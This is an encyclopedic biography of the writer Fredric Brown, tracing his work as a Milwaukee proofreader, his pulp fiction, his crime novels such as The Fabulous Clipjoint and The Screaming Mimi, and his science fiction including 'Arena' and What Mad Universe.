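# Fredric Brown: from Milwaukee proofreader to mystery and science-fiction writer

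## Office work, proofreading and the pulp magazines, 1925–1946

Fredric Brown (1906–1972) was an American writer who published 22 crime novels, five science-fiction novels, one mainstream novel and about three hundred short stories. People still read him mainly for his plots, jokes and endings. SF Encyclopedia's *Brown, Fredric* credits his science fiction with an elegance and polish rare in the field when he entered it in 1941. His best-known pieces are about a page long, including "Answer" (1954), in which a supercomputer declares itself God. He wrote in his spare time and earned his wages in offices and at a newspaper until his first novel, *The Fabulous Clipjoint* (1947), won an Edgar Award, the annual prize of the Mystery Writers of America.

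### When he started work

Brown grew up in Cincinnati, Ohio, where his first known job after school was in the office of a firm that resold machine tools. For thirty years the standard account of this period was Jack Seabrook's critical biography *Martians and Misplaced Clues* (1993), which relied on what Brown had written about himself. In December 2024 Curtis Evans, a historian of mystery fiction, published a different chronology in CrimeReads, based on dated records.

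| Event | 1993 biography | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's death | Spring 1920 | 2 December 1923 |
| Father's death | 1921 | 17 October 1926 |
| End of high school | June 1922 | 1925 |
| Machine-tool office | 1922–1924 | Probably 1925–1926 |

The evidence for the later dates is much stronger. Brown's senior class photograph at Hughes High School dates from 1925, when he was eighteen; the earlier dates would have him finishing at fifteen. Evans also worked out where the wrong dates came from. Seabrook took the mother's death from "It's Only Everything", a 1965 essay about how Brown lost his religion, and the father's death and the graduation from *The Office* (1958), Brown's only mainstream novel. Neither work is a reliable source for dates, and they differ on the year of the mother's death, which is 1920 in the essay and 1916 in the novel.

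The start of Brown's office job is less certain than his graduation. His father managed a machine-tool company in 1920, and Evans supposes that Brown went to work there after leaving school and stayed until his father died. This fits the rest of the evidence, but Evans offers no employment record.

Wrong dates persist in writing about Brown. Brantingham (2023), in *Fredric Brown*, still dates his parents' deaths to 1920 and 1921. Robert Bloch, the author of *Psycho* and a friend from the early 1940s, gave the wrong years for Brown's birth and first novel in the introduction to *The Best of Fredric Brown* (1976).

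*The Office* is more useful as a source on what the work was like. Its office boy, who is called Fred Brown, has taken a commercial course in bookkeeping, typing and salesmanship, and privately wants to be a writer. The real Brown belonged to his school's Commercial Club and Salesmanship Club and published stories and poems in the school magazine. The novel's firm trades under three extra names, including the Screw Machine Products Co., though it has no screw machines. Evans sees a resemblance to the Cincinnati mail-order business where Brown's father had once kept the books, which was prosecuted for fraud. The novel's details are not always reliable. The office clock is a Hammond, but the Hammond Clock Company opened in 1928, four years after the fictional office closes. Bloch considered the book an honest record of the 1920s and thought its honesty made it dull.

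### From stenographer to proofreader

After a semester at Hanover College in Indiana and another at the University of Cincinnati, both in 1927, Brown ran out of money for study. By April 1929 he was working as a stenographer. He married that month and moved to Milwaukee, Wisconsin, where he did the same work for a detective agency. According to the Thrilling Detective website, the agency was "supposedly" Pinkerton's. Evans points out that a stenographer there would have typed the detectives' reports, which is decent training for a crime writer. In 1932 Brown was an agent for the New York Life Insurance Company. Around the same time he worked for a printer, and while there he printed two small collections of his own poems, *Fermented Ink* (1931) and *Shadow Suite* (1932).

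Later in the 1930s he settled into proofreading for the *Milwaukee Journal* and various trade and pulp magazines. A newspaper proofreader compared the proof, a trial print of newly set type, with the writer's original text and marked every difference for correction. Errors were easier to spot on paper than in the type itself, which reads backward. A writer for *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*, handed a fresh piece of type in a printing museum, did not notice at first that two letters were swapped.

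The type came from a Linotype, a machine about seven feet tall with a keyboard in front and a pot of molten metal behind. Each keystroke released a small brass mould of one letter, called a matrix or "mat", which slid down a channel to join a row. When the row was full, the operator pushed a lever, and the machine poured hot metal against the moulds to cast the whole line as one solid bar, called a slug. The operator could fix a mistake before pushing the lever by swapping the wrong mat for the right one by hand. After that, somebody had to cast the entire line again. The Linotype was still far faster than older methods. A columnist in Country Life who had once set type by hand recalled needing about an hour for two inches of it, and noted that newspapers before the Linotype rarely ran to more than eight pages.

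The Linotype keyboard arranged letters by how often they occur in English, so its first two columns spelled ETAOIN and SHRDLU. An operator who made a mistake had to complete the line before starting another, and according to Time's *The Press Etaoin Shrdlu*, the easiest way was to run a finger down those two columns. The operator or the proofreader was supposed to throw the bad slug away, but often neither did, and the phrase appeared in print so regularly that it became a joke. Curator Magazine's *The Talented Mr. Shrdlu* recounts that a *Chicago Daily Tribune* humorist endorsed "the Hon. Etaoin Shrdlu" for mayor in 1931.

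It is unclear whether Brown was ever paid to run a Linotype. The blogger mporcius (2020), in *Four Fredric Brown SF Stories from 1942 and '43*, repeats a statement by the science-fiction writer Barry Malzberg that he was, and Thrilling Detective describes him as a typesetter at the *Journal*. Bloch, who knew him while he worked there, calls him a proofreader. From 1937 to 1946 Brown wrote a regular column on proofreading for the trade magazine *The American Printer*. A small press collected the columns in 2011 as *The Proofreaders' Page*.

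Brown, by his own account an atheist since his teens, also read proof for *The Layman's Magazine of the Living Church*, an Episcopal monthly, and sold it five pieces between 1940 and 1941. Two were mysteries about a crime-solving clergyman, Doctor Young.

### Selling to the pulps

In 1956 Brown told a newspaper that the copy he had to read gave him "professional nausea", and that he had started writing because he thought he could do better. This is probably partly true, but he said it almost twenty years later, and in the same year he told the Tucson Press Club that he had never written a true word in his life. His school stories and home-printed poems show that he wanted to write long before he had bad pulp copy to correct.

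Pulp magazines were cheap fiction magazines printed on rough paper, most of them devoted to a single genre such as detective stories, westerns, romance or science fiction. They paid by the word. Bloch remembered hundreds of contributors competing for a cent or two a word, which came to $50 to $100 for a 5,000-word story. They were the best market available to a beginner with a family and a steady job.

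Accounts date Brown's first sale to 1936, 1937 or 1938. The earliest story in the bibliographies is "The Moon for a Nickel", published in *Street & Smith's Detective Story Magazine* in March 1938, and Brantingham names it as the first he sold. The magazine would have bought stories for a March issue some months ahead, and the proofreading column had begun in 1937, so the 1937 date is easy to explain. Nothing in the listings supports 1936. Four more crime stories followed in 1939, along with a humorous-sounding item, "Let Colonel Cluck Answer Your Questions", in the trade paper *Independent Salesman*.

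Brown's output then rose sharply, and between 1940 and 1945 he published more than 120 stories, most of them crime. He was in his thirties, a father, with bad eyesight and poor health, and he did not serve in the war. Thrilling Detective's list has seven of his stories in issues dated September 1942, each in a different magazine, with titles such as "A Little White Lye" and "Satan's Search Warrant". He found a New York agent and kept track of markets and word rates. He also belonged to Allied Authors, a group that met at the Milwaukee Press Club. Many members came to drink and play poker, and Brown did both well, but Bloch recalled him as deadly serious when they discussed plots.

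According to Brantingham, the editors who bought these stories wanted a catchy opening, unusual characters, a new plot twist and "a smash finish". Magazines had to catch the attention of people browsing at newsstands, and a story had little room to recover from a slow start. "Town Wanted" (1940) begins with the thoughts of a hoodlum looking for a city to corrupt. He explains his plan, which starts with a tavern as a front, then moves on to corruptible politicians and finally gunmen. Titles mattered too, and Brown once paid a friend ten dollars for the right to use "I Love You Cruelly". A film producer bought "Madman's Holiday", published in a detective pulp in 1943, to use its ending in *Crack-Up* (1946).

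Brantingham thinks this training probably crippled Brown's style, though it made him attractive to editors. There is some truth in this, since even Bloch, who was fond of Brown and wrote for the same magazines, admits that some of his stories had cardboard characters and stilted dialogue. Brown seems to have regarded the formula as a condition of the job. He said there were no rules, and that a writer could leave out conflict, suspense, even a beginning and an end, but the hard part was "convincing everybody you're a genius." A writer selling by the word to *Ten Detective Aces* was in no position to try that. But the pulps did let him put almost any idea inside the formula, provided the story moved, and the best example is a fantasy about typesetting.

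### "Etaoin Shrdlu"

Brown published "Etaoin Shrdlu" in the fantasy magazine *Unknown Worlds* in February 1942. The narrator, Walter, is a retired Linotype man in a small town. A stranger asks him where he can have special matrices cut and then set a page of type in private. Walter sends him to the manufacturer for the matrices and to George Ronson, who publishes the local paper twice a week, for a Linotype. Ronson rents him the shop for a morning for fifty dollars and goes fishing. The stranger sets his page, smashes the matrices and leaves. A later letter more or less explains that the text was a formula for giving "pseudolife" to inanimate objects, which the stranger's people use on their robots, and that it may have affected the Linotype.

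Ronson asks Walter to set a wedding notice from a semi-literate correspondent, who has spelled "wedding" as "weding". When Walter presses the *d* key a second time, no *d* comes down. He assumes the channel is jammed, but when he holds the key down he hears the mechanism clicking normally. He then stops reading the copy and sweeps his fingers down the keys repeatedly, typing ETAOIN SHRDLU. The slug still begins "The weding of", because the machine sets the copy on the clipboard, including its misspellings, whatever he types.

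Ronson names the machine Etaoin Shrdlu and gets rich. It casts a hundred lines a minute instead of the normal six or so, and he takes in work from New York book publishers at fifty dollars an hour, twenty hours a day. Walter turns down a share and advises him to take a sledgehammer to the machine. By the time Ronson tries, it can squirt hot metal at him, and when he cuts the power, it generates its own. After setting a book on socialism and labor relations, it issues a manifesto and goes on a forty-hour week. When Ronson tries to stay away, it rolls toward him on casters and makes him work its hours. After setting a batch of love stories, it demands a second Linotype within twenty-four hours.

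Ronson, the owner, is ready to attack the machine again with a hammer hidden under his shirt, but Walter finds the way to stop it. He buys and borrows a dozen books on Buddhism and feeds them to the machine page by page from morning until ten at night. It slows, pauses at the ends of sentences as though thinking them over, and goes quiet. Walter explains that it has learned that all effort is futile and now sits "contemplating its cam stud". The two men take it apart to bury it in the yard, in the hole Ronson made when he dug up dirt for the machine to turn into type metal.

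Most of the print-shop detail makes the story's impossible events precise, though Gunn (2013), in *Five Golden Things*, also enjoys the slugs, minion molds and hoppers of dead metal for their own sake. When the *d* fails to drop, Walter checks overhead for a stoppage and finds none, then holds the key down and hears the cam turning as it should. He is still looking for a mechanical fault when Ronson tells him to skip it. An operators' *Linotype Manual* warns against mixing brass, zinc or other metals into the pot. Early in the story Ronson has to pick the stranger's broken brass out of the scrap for that reason, but a few weeks later he is feeding the machine ashes and waste paper, and it digests them. Even the attack on Ronson starts from a real hazard, as Gunn describes operators dodging streams of hot lead from a temperamental machine.

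The central idea also comes from shop talk, in which to "follow copy" means to set exactly what is on the sheet and leave the errors for someone else. Brown's machine follows that instruction literally and also believes what it sets. The strike, the love affair and the enlightenment all follow from that rule, so the ending is surprising but fair. Brown also prepares for it with the stranger's pimple, which finally reminds Walter of the mark on the Buddha's forehead. The story may also reflect Brown's work as a proofreader, who was paid to read whatever came across the desk, romance pulps included, without believing any of it.

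Brown wrote a second Linotype fantasy, "The Angelic Angleworm" (1943), a year after "Etaoin Shrdlu". A young man named Charlie Wills watches a fishing worm sprout wings and a halo, then collapses with sunburn in the rain while angry at a driver for whipping a horse. He eventually realizes that the Linotype in heaven that sets the story of his life has a faulty letter *e*, which turned the angleworm into an angel worm and his hate into heat. He gets the fault repaired by being in a town called Haveen at the moment of the next misprint. mporcius, who liked "Etaoin Shrdlu", found this story boring and precious, and at 36 pages in a modern collection it is long for a joke about typographical errors. Its construction is part of the problem. In "Etaoin Shrdlu", Walter discovers within a few pages that the machine follows copy, so the reader can dread the next book on Ronson's clipboard. Charlie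 learns his rule near the end, and until then the winged worm and the sunburn are just strange events.

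## The Fabulous Clipjoint and the crime novels, 1947–1963

Brown wrote his first novel, *The Fabulous Clipjoint*, in 1944, while he was still working as a proofreader in Milwaukee. (A clip joint is a bar or nightclub that cheats its customers.) *Mystery Book Magazine* ran it in April 1946 as "Dead Man's Indemnity", and the New York publisher E. P. Dutton published it as a book in March 1947. Accounts differ on how much the magazine cut. Thrilling Detective calls the magazine text heavily edited, and the first edition's copyright page, as transcribed in Author Wars' *The Fabulous Clipjoint*, describes it as "condensed". Brown's biographer Jack Seabrook compared the short versions of the early novels with the books and found only slight editing in this one.

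The Fabulous Clipjoint won the 1948 Edgar for best first novel. The Mystery Writers of America now also gives a prize for best novel, but the crime novelist Lawrence Block writes in CrimeReads that the first-novel award was its only prize for book-length fiction in the early years. He guesses that the founders avoided a best-novel prize because they expected bitter conflict if they competed with each other.

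### Ed and Am Hunter

Ed Hunter, a Chicago teenager, is an apprentice Linotype printer who works beside his father, Wallace. One night somebody beats Wallace to death and leaves him in an alley. The police treat it as the robbery of a drunk, and Ed doubts they will spend much time on it. His mother is dead and he has little affection for his stepmother, so he goes to his father's brother Ambrose, or Am, a carnival worker he has not seen for ten years. They assume that somebody had a reason to kill Wallace, and the stepmother, who takes the death very calmly, becomes a suspect. Block and Publishers Weekly's *The Fabulous Clipjoint* (2021) both link the plot to *Hamlet*, though here the uncle is on the son's side.

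Ed also learns that his father, Wallace, whom he had thought of as a hapless alcoholic, had adventures in Spain and Mexico, had several love affairs, and won a duel. Pulp International (2018) points out that none of this has anything to do with why Wallace died. A pulp editor buying 5,000 words would probably have cut it, but in the novel it gives Ed something to discover besides a murderer.

Brown gave Ed a trade he knew from his working life, and he spent time on Chicago's Near North Side researching the setting. The investigation takes place in Chicago, and the carnival comes in mainly through Am, though Brantingham describes the novel as having "the background of a sleazy carnival". Brown made fuller use of the carnival in *The Dead Ringer* (1948), the second Hunter novel, and in *Madball* (1953), which doesn't feature the Hunters. Evans thinks Brown first knew carnival life as a spectator.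 The Hagenbeck-Wallace Circus came to Cincinnati every year, and its parade started from the railroad depot in Brown's neighborhood.

Ed and Am Hunter appear in seven novels. Ed is young and idealistic, Am is more experienced, and they become private detectives together. Nobody seems to know whether Brown planned a series. Block thinks he may have enjoyed Ed's voice and the way the two men play off each other, or that someone at Dutton may have asked for more. The third book, *The Bloody Moonlight* (1949), lends some support to the second guess. Brown adapted it from "Compliments of a Fiend", a 1945 pulp story without the Hunters, changing the characters and plot to fit them. Seabrook prefers the original. Brown reused the story's title for the fourth book, in which Am disappears during a case involving the numbers racket, an illegal lottery. Kirkus Reviews (1950) found its plotting and characters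 competent but not distinguished, and thought the solution depended more on legwork than on reasoning. After a fifth Hunter novel in 1951, Brown did not return to the pair for eight years.

### Living by fiction

The success of *The Fabulous Clipjoint* brought Brown an eight-book contract with Dutton, and he moved to New York. Brantingham says he went in 1947 for a major editorial job at a chain of pulp magazines, which folded. Seabrook says he went in 1948 to work as a proofreader for the editor Leo Margulies, and quit after a misunderstanding over salary. Seabrook's account is easier to believe because Seabrook names the employer, and because *Mystery Book Magazine*, for which Margulies was buying stories, was still publishing Brown in 1950. From then on, Brown lived by writing fiction.

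His second wife, Elizabeth, whom he married in 1948, is the main source on how he wrote. She wrote a memoir, *Oh, for the Life of an Author's Wife*, in 1958, but it did not come out until 2017. She also wrote an introduction to his collection *Paradox Lost* (1973), which Pulp Serenade's *Fredric Brown's Writing Habits* (2009) quotes. "Fred hated to write but loved having written," she recalled. He would dust his desk, play the flute, read, play the flute again, fetch the mail and find somebody for a game of chess or cribbage, and by then it was too late to start. After some days of this, he would feel guilty enough to sit down at the typewriter. He averaged about three pages a day, and six or seven was unusual. When he couldn't work out a plot, he took a long bus trip to think about it, sometimes for days. By 1956, when the couple lived in Tucson, Arizona, he was spending six months of the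 year on a novel, working a few hours a day.

Elizabeth Brown said he was not prolific. Kirkus, on the other hand, had counted seven books in about three years and joked that he would soon rival Edgar Wallace, the English thriller writer famous for his speed. Part of the explanation is that Brown often started from a story he had already sold. Seabrook (2011) traces several of the novels back to magazines:

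| Novel | Earlier magazine story |
|---|---|
| *Murder Can Be Fun* (1948) | "The Santa Claus Murders" (1942) |
| *The Bloody Moonlight* (1949) | "Compliments of a Fiend" (1945) |
| *Night of the Jabberwock* (1950) | "The Gibbering Night" and "The Jabberwocky Murders" (both 1944) |
| *The Deep End* (1952) | "Obit for Obie" (1946) |
| *The Wench Is Dead* (1955) | "The Wench Is Dead" (1953) |

He also sold shortened versions of new novels to magazines, so he was paid twice for the same plot. This became harder in the 1950s, when smaller-format digests replaced the pulps and he could not sell many of his novels to magazines. Winning the Edgar had not made him rich. In a review of the memoir, the novelist James Reasoner was surprised at how little Brown earned from his books and stories, and noted that the couple sometimes had to borrow money to pay their bills.

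### *The Screaming Mimi*

Brown wrote the hard-boiled novel *The Screaming Mimi* (1949) while he lived in New York. Sweeney, a forty-three-year-old Chicago newspaperman and a drunk, is sitting on a bench in Bughouse Square, the local name for the park in front of the Newberry Library. Beside him is another drunk, Godfrey, called God for short. Later that night Sweeney joins a crowd outside the glass vestibule of an apartment building. Inside is Yolanda Lang, a stripper who seems to have survived an attack by the Ripper, a killer of young women. Her dog, which looks vicious, pulls down the zipper of her dress. Sweeney decides to sober up, return to his newspaper and find the Ripper, in the hope of spending one night with her.

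The key clue is a statuette called the Screaming Mimi, which Sweeney gets from a shop owner named Raoul Reynarde. Late in the book, he follows it up by taking a train to a small town in northern Wisconsin. The Ripper turns out to be Yolanda, whom an escaped lunatic had attacked years earlier. The witnesses had misunderstood the scene in the vestibule. Sweeney gets his story but loses Yolanda, and at the end he is back outdoors with two pint bottles, one of which he gives to a man called God.

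The solution works because the opening gives Sweeney and the reader reason not to suspect Yolanda, who is the victim and the woman he wants. Dutton's dust jacket nearly gives it away by showing a statuette whose shadow holds a knife. Stumpf, in *Talking About Fredric Brown*, admires how the book opens and closes with its hero talking to God. The return to the bench makes the ending bleaker than the murders do, because solving the case has taken away Sweeney's only reason for staying sober.

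### *Night of the Jabberwock*

Doc Stoeger, the hero of *Night of the Jabberwock* (1950), is another newspaperman who drinks. He has edited the *Carmel City Clarion*, a small-town weekly, for twenty-three years. Brown opens with Doc asleep at his desk, dreaming of a Jabberwock whose claws click on the street like mats dropping through a Linotype. It is Thursday evening and the paper is ready for the press. Doc works out that he has got the paper ready 1,196 times without having a big story.

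Doc then loses the few stories he has. The best is about a divorce and lists all the wife's charges of cruelty, but he hears at the bar that the charges are false and cuts the story to a paragraph. He fills the space with an item about a church rummage sale. Then the banker who gave him that item telephones and says, "This is murder." Doc shouts to his printer not to leave, but the banker is apologizing for the late change he needs, because the sale is off. Doc now has a nine-inch hole in his front page. During these comic scenes, Brown mentions that the deputy sheriff who has just turned down a drink will be dead before midnight.

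After twenty-three years of rummage sales, Doc gets a night full of news. A stranger invites him to a haunted house for a meeting of the Vorpal Blades, a society devoted to Lewis Carroll. The invitation suits Doc, who, as Cupp notes, wrote his doctoral dissertation on Carroll. An escaped lunatic is in the neighborhood, gangsters pass through town, and somebody robs the bank. Doc becomes a local hero, a kidnap victim, a kidnapper and a fugitive. The explanation turns out to be a human murderer with a motive, and Doc gets a confession.

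Reviewers have disagreed about whether Brown makes the story believable. Miriam Ottenberg, writing when the book was new, thought it a minor miracle that he made the mixture even faintly credible. Bill Pronzini, a crime writer who has done a great deal to promote Brown, thinks the events are too fantastical to explain at the end. In *Brownie Points* (2024), on his blog The Passing Tramp, Evans quotes Ottenberg, reports Pronzini's objection, and takes a position between them. He thinks the explanation just holds, though the killer's motives are a stretch, and he objects more to the melodramatic confession scene, which Brown kept from the pulp version. Dan Stumpf, reviewing the novel for the website Mystery*File in 2011, called it the greatest book in the English language, with no sign that he was joking, but found the drinking a bit ridiculous. Evans counts more than thirty drinks of hard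 liquor in one night.

The small town is more convincing than the plot. Evans believes it is largely based on Oxford, Ohio, where Brown's uncle Linn was a newspaper correspondent and the public health officer, a job that may have earned him the nickname "Doc". This is a guess, but Brown certainly knew how a newspaper page is put together. Much of the opening's humor comes from Doc having to find something the right length each time he loses a story.

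### The argument over the characters

Brantingham credits Brown with good plots and endings but little else. He finds most of the characters one-dimensional and the prose full of pulp clichés, and concludes that in the novels "the tough talk is there, but the soul is missing." He ranks Brown well below Georges Simenon and P. D. James.

Tellers of Weird Tales (2013) names the critic and novelist Anthony Boucher and Mickey Spillane, the creator of Mike Hammer, among Brown's admirers. Much of the praise for Brown does not answer Brantingham's criticism. Block says that he reads a first paragraph of Brown's and relaxes, knowing he is in good hands, but a book can have that effect and still have thin characters. Pronzini comes closer to an answer when he describes a joke running through Brown's work that is on all of us and too often "turns nasty". That fits *The Screaming Mimi*, where the joke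 about God on the bench is funny at first but miserable when it is repeated.

The best evidence that Brown had much more to offer than plot comes from the magazines. *Mystery Book Magazine* ran a shortened version of *The Screaming Mimi* as "The Deadly Weekend" in the fall of 1949, and Seabrook compared the two texts side by side. The plot survived, but the cuts included four paragraphs on Mozart's Symphony No. 40, whose restlessness Brown uses to describe Sweeney, much of Sweeney's slow physical recovery from his binge, and a passage in which he drains the bath and wonders whether he has just murdered a tub of water. Seabrook found the shortened version much less rewarding to read.

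A men's magazine also cut *Knock Three-One-Two* (1959), which follows several people through a single night in a city with a strangler at large. It reduced the novel to sixteen pages by removing nearly all of the characters' histories. In the novel, Benny Knox, a mentally disabled newsstand owner, learned so much about hellfire from his preacher father that he confuses his father in Heaven with his Heavenly Father. This confusion leads him to kill a man at the end. He still kills the man in the magazine version, but, as Seabrook says, it is harder to see why.

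Seabrook is an enthusiast, and Brantingham is right that some of the characters are one-dimensional. Yolanda has to stay more or less blank for the ending of *The Screaming Mimi* to work. Other characters introduce Reynarde, who is gay, with a string of slurs, although he proves cultured and intelligent and Sweeney gets on well with him. A Black waiter in *Knock Three-One-Two* speaks in a dialect that was already dated in 1959. But Brown wrote best about drunks, newspapermen and people who had failed at something, and Sweeney and Benny Knox are not one-dimensional.

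Brantingham also says that Brown is not a candidate for university seminars. Brantingham's own bibliography includes Lee Horsley's *The Noir Thriller* (2001), a scholarly study that examines three of Brown's novels. Block taught *The Fabulous Clipjoint* at Newberry College in 2019, though he admits the course was not a great success.

### Screen versions and the last books

Columbia released a film of *The Screaming Mimi* with Anita Ekberg in 1958. Evans thinks it is poor and much prefers *The Bird with the Crystal Plumage* (1970), the first film by the Italian director Dario Argento, who used the novel without crediting it. The French director Jean-Pierre Mocky filmed *Knock Three-One-Two* as *L'Ibis rouge* in 1975, though Brantingham calls *The Screaming Mimi* the only Brown novel adapted for the cinema.

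Television producers bought more of his work, mostly short stories for anthology series, which needed a new plot every week. The Browns missed the early broadcasts because Taos, New Mexico, where they lived from 1949 to 1952, had no reception. Seabrook's episode guide (2011) links Brown to five episodes of *Alfred Hitchcock Presents*. Other writers adapted three of his crime stories for the series in 1957. In 1959 Brown wrote the script for "Human Interest Story", adapting his own science-fiction story set in a newspaper office and the bar across the street. That year he also co-wrote the script for "A True Account", based on a story by the English crime writer Anthony Gilbert.

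Brown went to Los Angeles in the early 1960s to write more for Hitchcock, but Seabrook found little evidence that he wrote much, and the guide lists no Hitchcock script by him after June 1959. The writer William F. Nolan, a poker friend, had lunch with him there in 1961 and noticed that Brown's hands were shaking. Brown drank heavily and had asthma and later emphysema, and the Los Angeles smog eventually forced him back to Tucson.

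Brown published three crime novels in 1950 but usually only one a year after 1952. The last was a Hunter book, *Mrs. Murphy's Underpants* (1963), which Brantingham considers below his usual standard. He published nothing new after 1965 and died in Tucson in March 1972.

Most of his pulp crime stories were still available only in old magazines in 1984, when the small-press publisher Dennis McMillan began collecting them in limited editions, with introductions by Pronzini, Donald Westlake and others. The series reached nineteen numbered volumes by 1991. Haffner Press started a fuller collection of the short mysteries in 2017. A new edition of *The Fabulous Clipjoint* appeared in 2021 in the American Mystery Classics series, and Lume Books has reissued *Night of the Jabberwock*. Penguin Random House lists Brown among the authors in the Library of America.

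## Science fiction: "Arena", What Mad Universe and Martians, Go Home

Brown was already selling crime stories steadily when his first science-fiction story, "Not Yet the End", appeared in the Winter 1941 issue of the pulp *Captain Future*. Aliens looking for a slave race collect two specimens from Earth, find them too stupid to be useful, and leave; the specimens turn out to be monkeys from a zoo. The critic John Clute, in his SF Encyclopedia entry on Brown, finds Brown's polish unusual for 1941. It must have come partly from practice, since Brown had already learned to open fast and save a surprise for the end by writing for the detective pulps. Science fiction remained a sideline to the crime novels that earned most of his money, and Clute calls him "a kind of internal exile" in the field.

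### "Arena" and "The Waveries"

Brown's best-known longer story, "Arena", appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1944. Earth is at war with aliens called the Outsiders, and two evenly matched fleets are about to meet. Bob Carson, who pilots a one-man scout ship, blacks out and wakes up naked in a hot, blue, enclosed circle about 250 yards across. An Outsider is with him, a red sphere a yard wide with retractable tentacles, which Carson names the Roller.

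An ancient intelligence, the fusion of an entire race, speaks inside his head. It tells him it has foreseen that the battle would wipe out one side and cripple the other for good. It has therefore picked one fighter from each side, and it will destroy the loser's fleet.

An invisible barrier divides the arena, letting stones through but not Carson. He offers the Roller peace and feels a wave of hatred in reply. They throw things at each other, and Carson is wounded in the leg and develops blood poisoning. He has no water. The Roller tortures a lizard and tosses its body across the barrier, where Carson discovers that it is still alive. He realizes that it must have been unconscious when it crossed, so the barrier stops only conscious minds. He knocks himself out at the top of a slope and rolls to the other side. When the Roller comes over to look at him, he harpoons it and kills it with a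 stone knife. Back in his ship, he hears that the whole enemy fleet has fallen to pieces.

The solution in "Arena" is one a mystery writer would devise, since the reader sees the lizard when Carson does and could work out the answer first. The moral side of the story is cruder. Brown has the Roller refuse peace and torture a small animal so that readers won't much mind when it dies and its fleet is destroyed.

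Members of the Science Fiction Writers of America voted "Arena" into *The Science Fiction Hall of Fame* (1970), Robert Silverberg's anthology of the best stories from before the association began giving awards. By then the story had also reached television. Gene L. Coon wrote a 1967 *Star Trek* episode in which powerful aliens make Captain Kirk fight a reptilian captain, the Gorn, with their ships at stake. Herbert Solow, an executive at the studio, Desilu, later recalled that Coon believed the script was entirely his own until the research department noticed the resemblance. Solow thought Coon had read the story and forgotten it. The studio offered Brown a fair price for "Arena", and he sold it without knowing that the script already existed. He received a screen credit for the story. Coon's ending is nearly the reverse of Brown's, because Kirk decides that the Gorn may have been defending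 their territory and spares his opponent.

"The Waveries" (*Astounding*, January 1945) is about an invasion that nobody can fight. Radios start picking up Marconi's wireless test of 1901, greatly amplified, and then other early broadcasts. The signals are living things made of radio waves, and they consume electricity in every form. Lightning disappears, then engines stop, and the United States goes back to steam and horses. Brown, who was then a proofreader at the *Milwaukee Journal*, makes this life sound delightful, with amateur theatricals, town orchestras and plenty of small newspapers. Few invasion stories leave the losing side happier. The novelist Philip K. Dick thought, extravagantly, that it might be the most significant science-fiction story yet written.

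### *What Mad Universe*

Brown's first science-fiction novel, *What Mad Universe*, ran complete in the pulp *Startling Stories* in 1948, and Dutton published a longer version as a book in 1949. The magazine version is set in 1952. The book moves the date to 1954, as SFcrowsnest's *What Mad Universe by Fredric Brown (book review)* notes.

Keith Winton edits a pulp called *Surprising Stories*. While staying at his publisher's country estate, he has to finish the magazine's letter column, in which he answers readers as "The Rocketeer". One letter is from a teenage fan, Joe Doppelberg, who likes the girls on the covers but says he can imagine scarier monsters cold sober. That evening an unmanned rocket is due to hit the Moon. It carries a device that builds up a huge electric charge to make a flash visible from Earth. The rocket falls back and lands two yards from Keith. It kills everyone else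 on the estate, and searchers do not find Keith's body.

Keith's thoughts at the moment of the flash decide where he goes. According to Glenn (2016), in *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (30)*, he is thinking about his magazine and about Betty Hadley, the editor of a love-story pulp, whom he has just kissed. But in the 1948 text, he has already moved on from Betty to his cover artist, a nice man whose nightmares aren't bad enough for the customers, and is in the middle of a thought about what fans like Joe want when the flash comes.

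Keith finds himself on a strange lawn, gets a lift into town in a Model T Ford, and pays for a soda with a quarter. The druggist, trembling, buys the coin for 2,000 credits, about $200, because coins are illegal and he collects them. Keith then offers him a half-dollar dated 1943. The druggist recognizes the date as a known counterfeit from Arcturus, the star system with which Earth is at war, and screams for help to a seven-foot purple creature from the Moon who has just walked in. Soon citizens hear on the radio that they should shoot the spy on sight. Keith has meanwhile picked up the current *Surprising Stories*. The cover shows the scene he remembers, except that the monster is now truly horrible.

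He learns the rest of the rules from paperbacks. In this world's edition of H. G. Wells's *Outline of History*, a Harvard professor discovers space travel in 1903 when he rewires his wife's broken sewing machine and it vanishes. The professor loses several more before he starts numbering them and keeping records. The distance a machine travels is proportional to the cube of the number of turns on its generator, and the trip takes no time. Machines that reappear in air are wrecked, so open space is the only safe destination. Men reach the Moon in 1910. The current war depends on a handsome genius named Dopelle, who is engaged to Betty.

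Dopelle's companion is Mekky, an artificial brain that can read minds. Early in the war, Mekky learned from captured Arcturians how their ships find cities at night. Keith would be shot if he told anyone else the truth, but Mekky can read his mind and see that he isn't lying. However, Mekky is with the fleet. Keith tries to earn a living by writing science fiction, which only makes the authorities more suspicious. He joins with a criminal, steals a senator's private spaceship, teaches himself navigation overnight and narrowly avoids being blown up by a warship.

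Mekky explains that there are infinitely many universes, so every universe anyone can imagine exists. The flash threw Keith into the one he was thinking of, the one Joe Doppelberg would dream up. Dopelle is Joe as he would like to be. Brown has prepared for this quite carefully, including Dopelle's engagement to Betty. Joe visited the magazine's office on a Friday, the day after Betty started there.

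Keith has to repeat the accident to get out. The Arcturians have a new weapon that could destroy Earth, and Keith attacks the ship carrying it, alone, in a craft rigged to produce the same kind of flash. This saves the universe of Joe's teenage daydreams and sends Keith to one of his own choosing. It is almost the world he left, except that he now owns the magazine company and is with Betty.

*What Mad Universe* is an early example of recursive science fiction, which is science fiction about science fiction, including its writers, fans and conventions. Brown's best recursive joke is a small one in the receptionist's account of the business. In Joe's universe, *Surprising Stories* is an adventure magazine because a story set on Mars is not fantastic there, and the publisher is only now planning to start a science-fiction title.

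The issue of *Startling Stories* that ran the magazine version of *What Mad Universe* also printed letters from real fans like Joe. In a mock-solemn letter, Bob Tucker ranked the previous issue's letters as if they were the fiction. He added that he also liked the stories in the front and sometimes read them first.

Brown could make fun of all this and still write a good space adventure because he treats each silly idea as a fact with consequences. The Arcturians detect electric light, so cities hide at night under an artificial black fog called the mist-out. The fog makes the streets so dangerous that thousands of late travelers sleep on cots in Grand Central Station. Offices therefore open around seven in the morning and close at one, and New York has its nightlife in the afternoon. Keith figures out the afternoon nightlife for himself while standing at the reception desk of what used to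 be his office. A parody could have stopped at the purple monster, but Brown also works out how a war in space would change office hours, as competent science fiction ordinarily does. This makes Keith's danger feel real enough that the reader wants him to escape.

Anthony Boucher and J. Francis McComas, who edited *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, named *What Mad Universe* the best science-fiction novel of 1949, according to Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures* (2013), which also calls it rather dated now. Its treatment of women is especially dated. The female astronauts dress like pin-ups because they did on magazine covers, and Betty is treated as a prize in all three universes.

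### *Martians, Go Home*

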